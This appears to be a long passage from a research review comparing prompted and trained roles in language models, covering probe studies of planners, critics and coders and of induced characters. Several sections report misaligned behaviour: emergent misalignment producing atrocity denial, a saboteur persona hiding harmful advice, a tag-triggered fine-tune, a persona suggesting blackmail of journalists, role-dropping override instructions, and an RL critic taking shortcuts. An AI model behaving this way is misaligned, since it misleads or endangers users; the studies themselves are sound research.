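In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train gemma2-9b-instruct, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, to write plans in two small artificial worlds. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges three to five blocks into a required stack. In Logistics, a plane carries packages between locations. The planners received a starting state and a goal in formal notation and wrote the whole list of actions. On new problems of the same size, their plans reached the goal 97% to 100% of the time.

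A planner could do this by keeping track of the blocks or by imitating familiar sequences. To find out which, the researchers stopped each plan at a random step and listed every action the planner could write next. Most broke a rule, for example by lifting a block with another on top. The researchers added each candidate action to the plan so far, recorded the activations over its tokens, and trained a probe at every layer to separate valid actions from invalid ones.

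Often more than 90% of the candidate actions were invalid, so a probe that always answered "invalid" would have had high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid actions the probe finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. A probe that always answered "invalid" would have an F1 score of 0. The actual probes scored close to 1.0 from the middle layers upwards.

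Probes for facts about the world did less well. They detected almost perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but often failed to detect whether one particular block was on another. In Logistics, the location of a package was the hardest fact to read. The arm is empty about half the time, while most statements about pairs of blocks are false, so the probes for block pairs had few positive examples to learn from. The weak scores may therefore reflect limits of the probes more than limits of the planners.

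The planners' output probabilities gave a different result. Emami and colleagues counted how often a planner gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The result depended heavily on the training plans, which came from three sources. The first was a conventional planning program, which produced efficient plans. The second was random walks, which took arbitrary valid actions and treated the state where they ended as the goal. The third was random walks that could not return to a state they had already visited. The table also shows how the planners did on larger Blocksworld problems than they had trained on.

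| Training plans | Valid actions all ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions all ranked first, Logistics | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, no repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% | 0% |
| Efficient plans | 9% | 4% | 59% | 6% |

Emami and colleagues connect the gap between the probes and the probabilities to other findings that models "know more than they say". Much of the gap can be explained more simply by the plans a planner was trained on. Suppose five actions are valid and only one leads towards the goal. A planner trained on efficient plans should give that one nearly all the probability, and nothing in its training teaches it to rank the four useless actions above the forbidden ones. A planner trained on random walks learns to give useless actions some probability because its training plans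 include them. The ranking test therefore partly measures whether a planner gives probability to useless actions, which a team doesn't need it to do.

Results on the larger problems support this reading. The planner with the best rankings never reached the goal on problems with six or more blocks, although 72% of its six-block plans contained only valid actions. Probes for valid actions still worked well on all three planners. A planner can evidently represent which moves the rules allow without being able to find a route to the goal.

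The researchers report no probes of gemma2 before training. Earlier work they cite found untrained models poor at judging whether an action was valid, but it looked only at the models' outputs, which the table shows can be very misleading. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the representation of validity changes the plan. The trained planner therefore passes part of the representation test, but there is no evidence yet on whether the representation affects the plan or how much of it existed before training.

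### Training a model only to verify

Unlike planners and coders, a critic judges existing work rather than producing something new. If judging and producing were separate skills, training a model as a critic should not change its ability to solve problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics with three Qwen2.5 models.

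The researchers used RL to train one version of each model to solve problems and a second version to judge solutions. The second version also wrote solutions, but it was rewarded only for correctly judging whether they were right or wrong. A program checked the answers, and the researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for the model to judge. They then tested both versions at solving six sets of problems and at verifying solutions written by another model.

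| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to verify | Verifying, untrained | Verifying, after training to solve | Verifying, after training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to verify were about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them, and their reasoning was much shorter. The largest averaged 1,152 tokens per problem instead of 4,458.

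Chen, Wang and colleagues describe the effect as running in one direction, since training to solve did little for verification. That holds for the two smaller models, but in the largest, training to solve raised verification by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to verify. In the smallest model, matching the solver also took only a small gain. With a majority vote over many answers to each MATH500 problem, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the one trained to solve 54.2% and the one trained to verify 55.2%.

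Training as a critic may help a model solve problems because it provides a lot of practice at solving. A critic can judge an answer by working out the problem again and comparing, and RL rewards all the reasoning that leads to a correct verdict. The researchers prefer another explanation, that the model learned to notice its own mistakes as it made them and so stopped wasting tokens on pointless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into the first steps of 1,545 solutions and asked each model to continue. The model trained to verify recovered much more often than the others. This supports their explanation, but a model that had practised solving might also recover more often.

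Either way, the roles require overlapping abilities, so giving a critic its own weights doesn't guarantee that its abilities are separate from those of the agents it checks. But all of this evidence is behavioural, and two models can improve at the same task through different internal changes.

### Where verification happens

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides internal evidence on a simpler form of verification. The researchers used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can be combined to make 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. The trained model always wrote its reasoning in the same form, trying one combination after another and marking each failure "not 28" and the success "this works", so the researchers knew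 exactly where every verdict would appear.

A probe on the activations just before the verdict usually predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the attempt had succeeded. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model report success after a failed attempt, or failure after a successful one.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. An attention module has many *heads*, each of which draws on earlier text in its own way. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model had just found a correct answer. When they switched off those 33, the model almost always failed to recognise its correct answers and kept searching. They cut the number to three, all in layer 17, by choosing the heads whose weights most strongly activated "success" neurons in later layers. Switching off the neurons had less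 effect. The model became less sure, but "this" remained its most likely next word.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model, before RL, with five worked examples in the prompt to show it the game and the format. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing the insides of a prompted role and a trained one. Switching off the larger group of heads again disrupted verification nearly every time, though sometimes the model rejected a correct answer and later accepted it. Switching off the three special heads disrupted it less often. They suggest that RL strengthened a mechanism the base model already had and concentrated it in a few heads.

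The first half of that claim has good support, since the same kind of component mattered before and after training. The second half is less certain because the researchers chose the three heads for disabling verification in the trained model, so one would expect them to work better there. Perhaps a different three would have disabled verification in the base model just as well. Other ways of scoring the heads also found other small groups that disabled verification in the trained model, so the three heads are not the whole mechanism even there.

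Checking a CountDown answer only requires comparing it with a number in the prompt, but a software critic usually has nothing so simple to compare a program with. In a larger model trained on many kinds of reasoning, switching off the corresponding heads typically made the model reject a correct answer and then correct itself a moment later, which suggests it had other ways to check.

### Critics of code and research ideas

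The best comparison of a prompted critic with trained ones measures only performance. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, write programs for competition problems and revise them after a critic commented. The critic was the same model with a prompt, a version trained by SFT, or a version trained by SFT and then RL.

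For SFT, the researchers gave the model the test results and had it write critiques, then trained it to produce those critiques without the results. In RL, a critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The last column is an F1 score for judging whether programs were correct, averaged over correct and faulty programs.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Judging score |
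|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
| SFT | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| SFT, then RL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |
| Prompted, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% | – |

SFT made the critic a clearly better judge but no more useful, because its advice fixed more programs but also broke more, and the two effects cancelled out. RL barely improved its judgement further, but its advice then fixed more programs and broke far fewer. A critic thus needs at least two abilities, judging work and giving usable advice, and they don't necessarily improve together. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a separate critic in two stages so that it learns both.

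A probe for faulty code might therefore find little difference between the SFT critic and the RL critic, although the RL critic was much more useful. To detect what RL added, researchers would also have to look for something like a representation of the repair.

In the last row of the table, the prompted critic did as well as the RL critic when it had the test results. A team whose critic can run thorough tests might get most of the benefit without training, though few real projects have tests as complete as a programming competition's.

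The RL critic's advice also helped a model other than its own coder. It raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, from 20.61% to 23.03% after one revision and 25.45% after five. Its advice led to larger rewrites than the prompted critic's. On another set of problems, more of the revised programs were correct overall, but more also ran out of time (16.61% instead of 10.54%).

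Training helped even more when the critic had to predict the result of an experiment. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to read a proposed change to a machine-learning program and predict whether it would make the results better, worse or no different. These predictions are useful because the real test may require training a whole model. With prompts alone, Qwen-3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters were right 41.3% and 36.4% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 55.6% and 60.3% after SFT, and to 60.7% and 63.3% after RL.

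Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 46.6%, but that comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers had sorted their examples by how much help Gemini needed to predict the result, and drew about a third of the test from each group. Gemini had therefore already got about two thirds of the test examples wrong eight times in a row. The comparison between each Qwen model and its own trained version doesn't have this problem.

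Whether RL improved the 9-billion-parameter critic depended on the format of its critiques. One version had to compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria before giving a verdict, while another wrote free-form critiques. After SFT they were about equally accurate, at 55.6% and 54.6%. RL then raised the first to 60.7% and lowered the second to 40.3%, slightly worse than the untrained model, as the free-form critiques became shorter and more superficial. Rewarding correct verdicts can evidently make a critic less accurate if nothing prevents it from taking shortcuts.

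Bai and colleagues then had Gemini propose 16 ideas at a time and used a critic to choose which one to test. Across 29 tasks, grouped into 11 areas, the average score was 38.77 without a critic, 39.22 with the untrained 9-billion-parameter model and 41.51 with the trained one. Training had improved the critic's predictions by nearly 20 points but raised the score for the finished work by only about 2, perhaps because Gemini still supplied all the ideas. The largest improvement was in language modelling, from 18.04 without a critic to 32.57 with the trained one, but almost none of it came from training, since the untrained critic reached 32.48.

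Neither Xie and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues examined activations. Their results show that training can make a much better critic than prompting does, but they don't show what training changed inside the model.

### Coders

Coding is the easiest of the three roles to study from the inside, because tests can show at every stage whether the program works. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes to read properties of the current program from the residual streams of two models working as coding agents. The models made 22,714 attempts at 1,231 real software tasks, with a median length of 52 steps per attempt.

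Silva and colleagues measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best AUC for predicting whether the program passed all its tests was 0.83 in a Qwen model and 0.73 in one called Laguna. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and slightly weaker in the last one. Probes could also predict the program's state better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, a range they call the agent's programming horizon.

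The horizon may not mean that the model already represents the code it is going to write. A representation of how hard the task is, or of how well the work is going, would also predict success many steps later. In addition, the median attempt contained only two edits, and each program kept its label until the next edit, so the program 25 steps ahead may often be the one the agent already has.

The two agents received their task through a prompt, and their earlier training may well have included a lot of code. To separate the effects of prompting and training, researchers need pairs of models that differ only in their training. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared Qwen2.5-Coder models with general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in a subject rather than a team role, but this is the most direct comparison of a coder's internals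 with those of its base model.

The models read short Python programs whose output was a single digit. At each layer, the researchers asked two questions about the hidden state at the end of the prompt:

- Can a probe read the correct digit from it?
- Can the model itself turn it into the correct digit? To find out, they copied the state into a second run that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish.

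The probe could usually read the answer before the model could use it. In the 7-billion-parameter coder, the gap averaged 10.7 of the 28 layers. This illustrates why a successful probe is weak evidence of causation.

Chen, Guo and colleagues found that code training increased the share of programs for which a usable answer formed and survived to the output. The improvement was largest for loops and function calls, and smaller for conditionals and tracking a variable's value. The code-trained models still failed in the same ways as the general models, either because a readable answer never became usable or because later layers spoiled a usable one.

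On a separate test of predicting a program's output, the 7-billion-parameter coder scored 50.5% and its general counterpart 49.0%, a difference of three problems out of 200. Such scores can be badly misleading, as they are for the smallest pair. The half-billion-parameter coder scored 1.0% and the general model 7.0%, mainly because the coder nearly always copied the question marks that stood for the missing answer. The few times it did give an answer, it was right more often than the general model.

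Other studies also find continuity between general models and their trained versions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a feature in a Gemma base model that was active when code was wrong. The same feature still detected wrong code after general instruction training, although its F1 score fell from 0.821 to 0.772 while the share of problems the model solved rose from 29.9% to 38.4%. Steering with a related feature corrected some faulty programs both before and after training. These results show that a detector for faulty code can exist in a base model and survive further training, though the model was not trained for a coding role.

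Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found neurons specific to single programming languages in both a Qwen coder and a general model, Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the neurons for one language sharply reduced the model's ability to write that language and had little effect on the others. The two models differ in size and origin, so comparing them can't show what code training adds. But since Llama also has such neurons, finding them in a coder is not evidence of a trained role.

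An adapter should make the comparison cleaner, because the base model stays the same. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained four adapters for a small Qwen model, one on code, one on dialogue and two on general instructions in English and Chinese. They disabled parts of each layer and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed.

For each adapter, Zuo and colleagues listed the seven most important of the 24 layers. The first three layers were on every list, and the code list also included layers 10, 12 and 14. The average overlap between two lists (the layers they shared divided by all the layers on either list) was 39.5%, which corresponds to about four shared layers out of seven. Two random lists of seven would overlap by only about 18%, so the adapters had quite a lot in common. Zuo and colleagues, however, consider the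 overlap limited and conclude that the important layers depend on the task.

Disabling part of a layer removes what the base model does there as well as anything the adapter added, so a layer could rank highly for code because the base model already used it to read code. In a related test, the layers' importance in the base model correlated strongly with their importance after training (0.63 to 0.89 across five adapter set-ups), so much of the ranking may predate the adapter.

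### The missing comparison

No study has prompted a model to act as a planner, critic or coder, trained a copy of it for the same role, and compared the internals of the two on the same tasks. Lee and colleagues came close, but their prompt consisted of worked examples of a number game, and they chose the three attention heads they studied from the trained model.

An experiment on a critic would need to test the original and the trained weights, each with and without the role prompt. In all four conditions, the model would read the same programs, half of them faulty, and answer the same question about a particular line. The researchers would record activations before the answer begins, so that they don't mistake a specialist's vocabulary for a difference in judgement.

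Researchers could then train a probe for faults on the original model without a prompt and apply it unchanged to the other three conditions. They could also train a new probe for each of those conditions. If the old probe works everywhere, neither the prompt nor the training has changed where the model holds this information. If only a new probe works on the specialist, training has changed how the model represents faults. To test causation, they would search for the important heads separately in each condition, then switch off each group of heads in all four. They should also repeat the analysis on only the programs that every version judged correctly, because a difference between the prompted critic and the trained one might otherwise arise only because one was right more often.

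Most of the work needed to compare a fine-tuned planner with its base model is already done. Emami and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, so unloading one restores the original gemma2. That model may be unable to write a good plan, but it can still be given the plans that the specialist wrote, with every valid and invalid next action attached. If probes on its activations also score close to 1.0, training taught the planner to use rules that gemma2 already represented.

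## The same character induced by prompt and by training

Researchers have partly compared prompting with training for characters, a comparison that is missing for planners, critics and coders. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting and SFT barely changed how models playing historical figures represented truth, while two other kinds of training changed it more. Two other projects compared only the behaviour of prompted and trained characters, and their results differ on which kind is harder to dislodge.

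### Fifteen characters from the past

Researchers know roughly what a character based on a historical figure should believe. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, but rejected the false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. For each of 15 characters, Sturgeon and colleagues had Claude write 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe should rate only the first kind as more true if the model takes on the character's beliefs, but both kinds if the model simply gets worse at recognizing falsehoods.

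The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- a detailed system prompt giving the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the context without naming the character;
- SFT on 300 answers that Claude had written in character, using a LoRA adapter;
- character training, a longer procedure from *Open Character Training*.

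They compared these with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Their misaligned models had learned to give bad medical advice. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, while the original model never did. The character experiments mainly used the same Llama model, and the researchers repeated them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

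### Measuring a shift in truth

The researchers trained their truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. It scores the residual stream at a statement's last token. Raw scores also move for irrelevant reasons, such as the format of the chat, so the researchers calibrated them:

c = (s − F) / (T − F).

Here s is the statement's raw score, and F and T are the average scores of statements known to be false and true. A typical falsehood therefore has a calibrated score of 0 and a typical truth a score of 1. Suppose that in the original model F is −2, T is 3 and the aether claim scores −1, which gives it a calibrated score of 0.2. If training raises F to −1 and the claim's raw score to 1 but leaves T at 3, the calibrated score becomes 0.5. The *lift* is the change in calibrated score, here 0.3.

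Training can also rotate the direction that represents truth, which would make the old probe inaccurate on the new model. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each model whose weights had changed, and kept the original probe for prompts and in-context examples.

These are the main results for Llama. The last two columns come from conversations in which the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

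| Training | Probe result | Claim defended when challenged | Later answer consistent with claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three probe results use different measures. The figures for SFT and emergent misalignment are lifts at layer 56. The figure for character training is a gap at layer 30, which is the lift of claims the character would have believed minus the lift of claims it would have rejected. Layer 30 is also a poor choice because the original probe did no better than chance there on Llama's chat format. At layer 56, the gap for character training was 0.201, and the corresponding gap for SFT was within 0.04 of zero. Character training clearly moved the truth representation more than SFT did, but we can't tell from these numbers how it ranks against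 emergent misalignment.

The 0.28 also comes from different statements. It is the average for two categories, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them, which shifted more than any of the other 11 tested. The average over all 13 is about 0.11, and ordinary facts barely shifted. It is still striking that training on medical advice affected a model's representation of history at all.

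The emergently misaligned models were also trained on more data than the SFT models, so the researchers ran a control in which they trained models to play Ada Lovelace on equally many examples. With 7,049 examples, the lift on Llama was 0.17 for Lovelace and 0.44 for emergent misalignment. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its false claims, and the misaligned model defended 45.8%. On Qwen, the lifts were −0.05 for Lovelace and 0.29 for emergent misalignment. With 4,000 examples, both lifts on Qwen were close to zero, but the misaligned model still defended its claims four times as often as the Lovelace model. The amount of training therefore does not explain the difference in behaviour, although the control covers only one character.

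### Keeping the voice and dropping the claim

Every challenge used the same words, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, an SFT-trained Darwin asserts that the aether carries light waves. When challenged, the model replies "I confess I am no physicist" and regrets having spoken with such certainty. It withdraws the claim but stays in character. A role's endurance therefore has at least two parts, because a model can keep the character's manner under pressure while giving up the character's judgement.

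The SFT models defended 64.9% of the claims that were true both in the character's time and today, but only 0.5% of the false claims that the character would have rejected. Their rate for outdated beliefs, 14.2%, lies between the two, so the character had some influence. The probe scores also predicted which claims a model would defend. The models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

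Probe scores track behaviour less closely in emergent misalignment. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category at high rates, including simple geography errors whose probe scores had hardly changed. Llama defended 56% of false claims but only 35% of true ones, so a general tendency to defend its answers does not fully explain the result. A model can evidently defend a claim that it still represents as false, so a role could also pass the endurance test without passing the representation test.

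### The prompt that stayed in place

The models trained on a character also had the character's system prompt during the tests. In the notation used earlier, the experiment compares f(r + x; w) with f(r + x; w + Δw). The main results do not include f(x; w + Δw), the trained model without its prompt, so they do not show the effect of the weights alone or whether the character remains when the prompt is removed. The researchers left out the prompt in one side analysis, but they reported only averages over all kinds of statement.

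The design does allow an estimate of what SFT added to the prompt. Using the original probe at layer 56, the researchers measured how far the claims that the character would have believed moved relative to those the character would have rejected. This relative shift was 0.86 with the prompt alone and 0.93 with the prompt and SFT, on the probe's raw scale. The difference of 0.07 is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so SFT did not detectably change the truth representation. It did make the performance much more convincing, as a judge's rating of how much the model's opinions sounded like the character's rose from 59.0 to 86.8 out of 100.

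The training data may explain part of this. All 15 characters answered the same 300 questions, and the published examples include questions about who the character is, whether people can change and which smell brings back a memory. A model can learn Darwin's prose style from such answers but will learn little about the aether. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that stated false claims directly, and the resulting beliefs often held up under challenge. The weak result here may therefore be due more to training on 300 short conversations than to a general limit of SFT.

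Sturgeon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that SFT points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment gives it a different worldview. As evidence, they cite how far each rotates the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.97 after SFT and 0.58 after emergent misalignment, but the first figure is from layer 30 and the second from layer 56. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 after SFT and 0.40 after character training. Character training thus rotated the truth direction more than emergent misalignment did, so rotation is poor evidence that emergent misalignment is different in kind.

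The rotation also makes the size of character training's effect hard to measure. The gap of 0.201 came from new probes. The original probe gave a gap of only 0.04, but recalibrating its scale on the trained models, while keeping its direction, raised the gap to 0.39. All three gaps are positive, and the models' behaviour is consistent with this. After character training, they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

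### How character training works

*Open Character Training*, by Maiya and colleagues, used three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 11 characters. Most of the characters are styles of assistant, such as sarcastic, remorseful, poetic or loving. One is a saboteur that hides harmful suggestions in apparently helpful advice. The procedure has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution, which is a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous assistant's constitution includes a willingness to tease people gently.
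2. A larger model answers questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answers the same questions without it. The small model then trains on these pairs to prefer the larger model's answers. The constitution is absent from the training text, so the small model has to produce the character without being told about it.
3. The small model writes about itself. It produces 10,000 pieces such as letters to an earlier version of itself and encyclopedia-style biographies, plus 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. It then trains on this text by SFT.

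The second stage resembles the context distillation described earlier, which also trains a prompt's effect into the weights. The third adds detail missing from the constitution. Maiya and colleagues suspect that this detail makes the character more robust, but they did not vary the kind or amount of self-description to find out why it helps.

They also tested whether training changed the model's preferences. They gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge then inferred the choice from the model's next answer. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three were trained on the loving character, it was 0.87. The training also made the models avoid traits that conflicted with the character, although the constitutions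 described only traits the model should have.

### Asking a model to drop the act

To test robustness, Maiya and colleagues added one of eight instructions to each of 500 user messages. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to the model's real identity. Another was to answer in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then used a classifier to identify the character from each answer.

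Prompted characters often reverted to the ordinary assistant. Steered characters persisted much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained characters were the most recognizable on average. A judge also found them more coherent than prompted ones, preferring the trained model's answer in 89.2% of comparisons on Llama and 93.4% on Qwen, but only 56.5% on Gemma, the smallest of the three models.

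A second test put the old assistant into the conversation. The original model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. These are the classifier's F1 scores for recognizing the character in the continuation:

| Model | Stage 2 only | Stages 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

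Both versions were trained to have the same character, so how well it lasted did not depend only on whether the weights had been changed. The kind of training mattered too, though the second version was also trained for longer.

The eight instructions are a harsher test for prompted characters than for trained ones. Several of them tell the model to disregard earlier instructions about style, and a prompted character consists of such instructions. A prompted model that drops its character may therefore only be obeying the most recent request. A trained model that stays sarcastic when a user asks for a neutral answer is more robust but also harder to control.

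### Two sentences of Voldemort

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to the opposite result with *Personascope*, a set of 30 test items that measures how deeply a model has adopted a character. Its two main scores range from 0 to 1. Identity depth measures whether the model presents itself as the character and keeps doing so under pressure, for example when asked to drop any role and say which language model it is. Value drift measures how far the character changes the model's behaviour, mostly on harmful requests and moral questions.

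The researchers made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 adopt the character of Lord Voldemort in four ways. One fine-tuned version was meant to do so only when the prompt contained a particular pair of tags, which the prompts in this test did.

| Method | Identity depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
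| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with in-context examples refused, while the ordinary fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising material about them. When the character was Stalin, the system prompt again matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, but the fine-tuned models scored higher on some measures of value drift.

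The same prompts changed Claude Haiku 4.5 much less. With a system prompt, it reached an identity depth of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity, but it kept answering as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's training suppresses other characters. If so, Claude's resistance shows how well a trained role, in this case the assistant, can withstand prompting. The depth of a prompted role would then depend on how firmly earlier training had fixed the default role.

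A model with emergent misalignment can also claim an identity that doesn't match its behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute trained a model that began to call itself Thor and describe itself as exposing threats to the AI community. Berczi and colleagues gave it a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. It named itself Thor all eight times they asked, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests.

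The scores come from small samples. The four Voldemort versions had 32 samples per question, but most other combinations had eight. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and for only two characters. Their error estimates do not include variation between training runs, so a second fine-tuned Voldemort might score differently. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same identity scores as the first.

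The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Four versions of the Voldemort prompt that told the model to stay in character scored between 0.91 and 0.99 for identity and between 0.56 and 0.66 for value drift. "You are Lord Voldemort" alone scored 0.85 for identity but only 0.18 for value drift. The wording of the tests mattered even more. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which Voldemort justified his claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and one score for the tag-controlled model fell from 0.80 to zero. The researchers used the open questions for their main results.

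### Why the two results differ

A reader of the Personascope post objected that *Open Character Training* had found prompts far more fragile than training, and wondered whether larger models follow system prompts better. That is plausible, since the prompted models that took on characters deeply in Personascope were GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while *Open Character Training* trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

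The prompts and characters also differed. The Voldemort prompt told the model to answer all subsequent questions in character, which covers questions about its true identity. Maiya and colleagues' prompt described an assistant's values and traits and told the model not to disclose them, but gave no instruction for when a user asks it to stop playing the character. Voldemort is a famous character with a distinctive voice, whereas a nonchalant assistant differs from the default one in only a few habits.

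The two studies also used different training. Personascope compared prompts with fine-tuning but never with the full character-training procedure, so a prompt that works better than fine-tuning might still work less well than character training. Sturgeon and colleagues used both kinds of training on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the rate of defending the character's beliefs rose from prompting to SFT to character training. But their trained models kept the prompt, so these results show what training adds to a prompt, not whether it could replace one. On identity alone, their results agree with Personascope's, with the prompted models identifying as the character 100% of the time and the SFT models 98.4%.

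Nobody has reported a fair test of the two methods. Researchers would need to give one large model the same character by prompt and by character training, remove the prompt from the trained version, and test both versions with the eight instructions and the Personascope questions.

### Personality traits and public figures

Other comparisons suggest that the answer also depends on the character the model has to take on. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the five traits of a standard personality test, using either a prompt with examples or a LoRA adapter trained for each trait. The table shows how much each method raised the share of answers that a classifier recognized as having the trait. A value of 1 would mean the share rose from none of the answers to all of them.

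| Trait | Gemma 2B, prompt | Gemma 2B, adapter | Llama 8B, prompt | Llama 8B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning expresses traits most strongly but somewhat reduces ability. Its advantage over prompting comes entirely from agreeableness. On the other four traits, prompting and fine-tuning scored within 0.13 of each other, with prompting usually slightly ahead. The classifier came from the same earlier project as the training data, which may have favoured the fine-tuned models. On a test of general knowledge, prompting and fine-tuning each lowered the Gemma model's score by an average of about 7 percentage points, and neither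 lowered the Llama model's score much. Steering, which they report only for Gemma, raised the traits by 0.10 to 0.64 and lowered the test score by an average of 26 points.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, covered 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. They describe comparing prompting, steering and fine-tuning, but report results only for the first two. For steering, they followed Anthropic's persona vectors method and added a constant vector at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

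For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. For recognizable types such as pirates and athletes, the scores were 67.1 and 88.7. Steering handled the role of a doctor, the closest of these to a job in a team, among the worst. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the facts and vocabulary a particular identity needs. Their method may explain some of the failure, since Heyman and Vandeputte had much more success steering at every layer than at one. Steered answers also averaged only 44.0 for relevance, so many had little to do with the question.

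### Where the training acts

Two models can learn the same behaviour equally well and still differ in how far it spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it in others, such as home repairs. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the size of the LoRA adapter and other settings. When training could change every layer, the results lay close to a single line for each pair of fields:

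Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is the rate of unsafe answers in the training field and q is the rate in the other field. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over from one field to the other. Gentler training settings reduced this carry-over mainly by making the model learn less in the training field, which moved it to a lower point on the line without changing the slope.

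Restricting training to a few layers did change the slope. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose both lines passed through the point where half the advice in each field is unsafe. If two models, one on each line, both gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the one on the steeper line would give unsafe repair advice 79% of the time and the other 68%. Testing them only on medicine would not reveal this difference.

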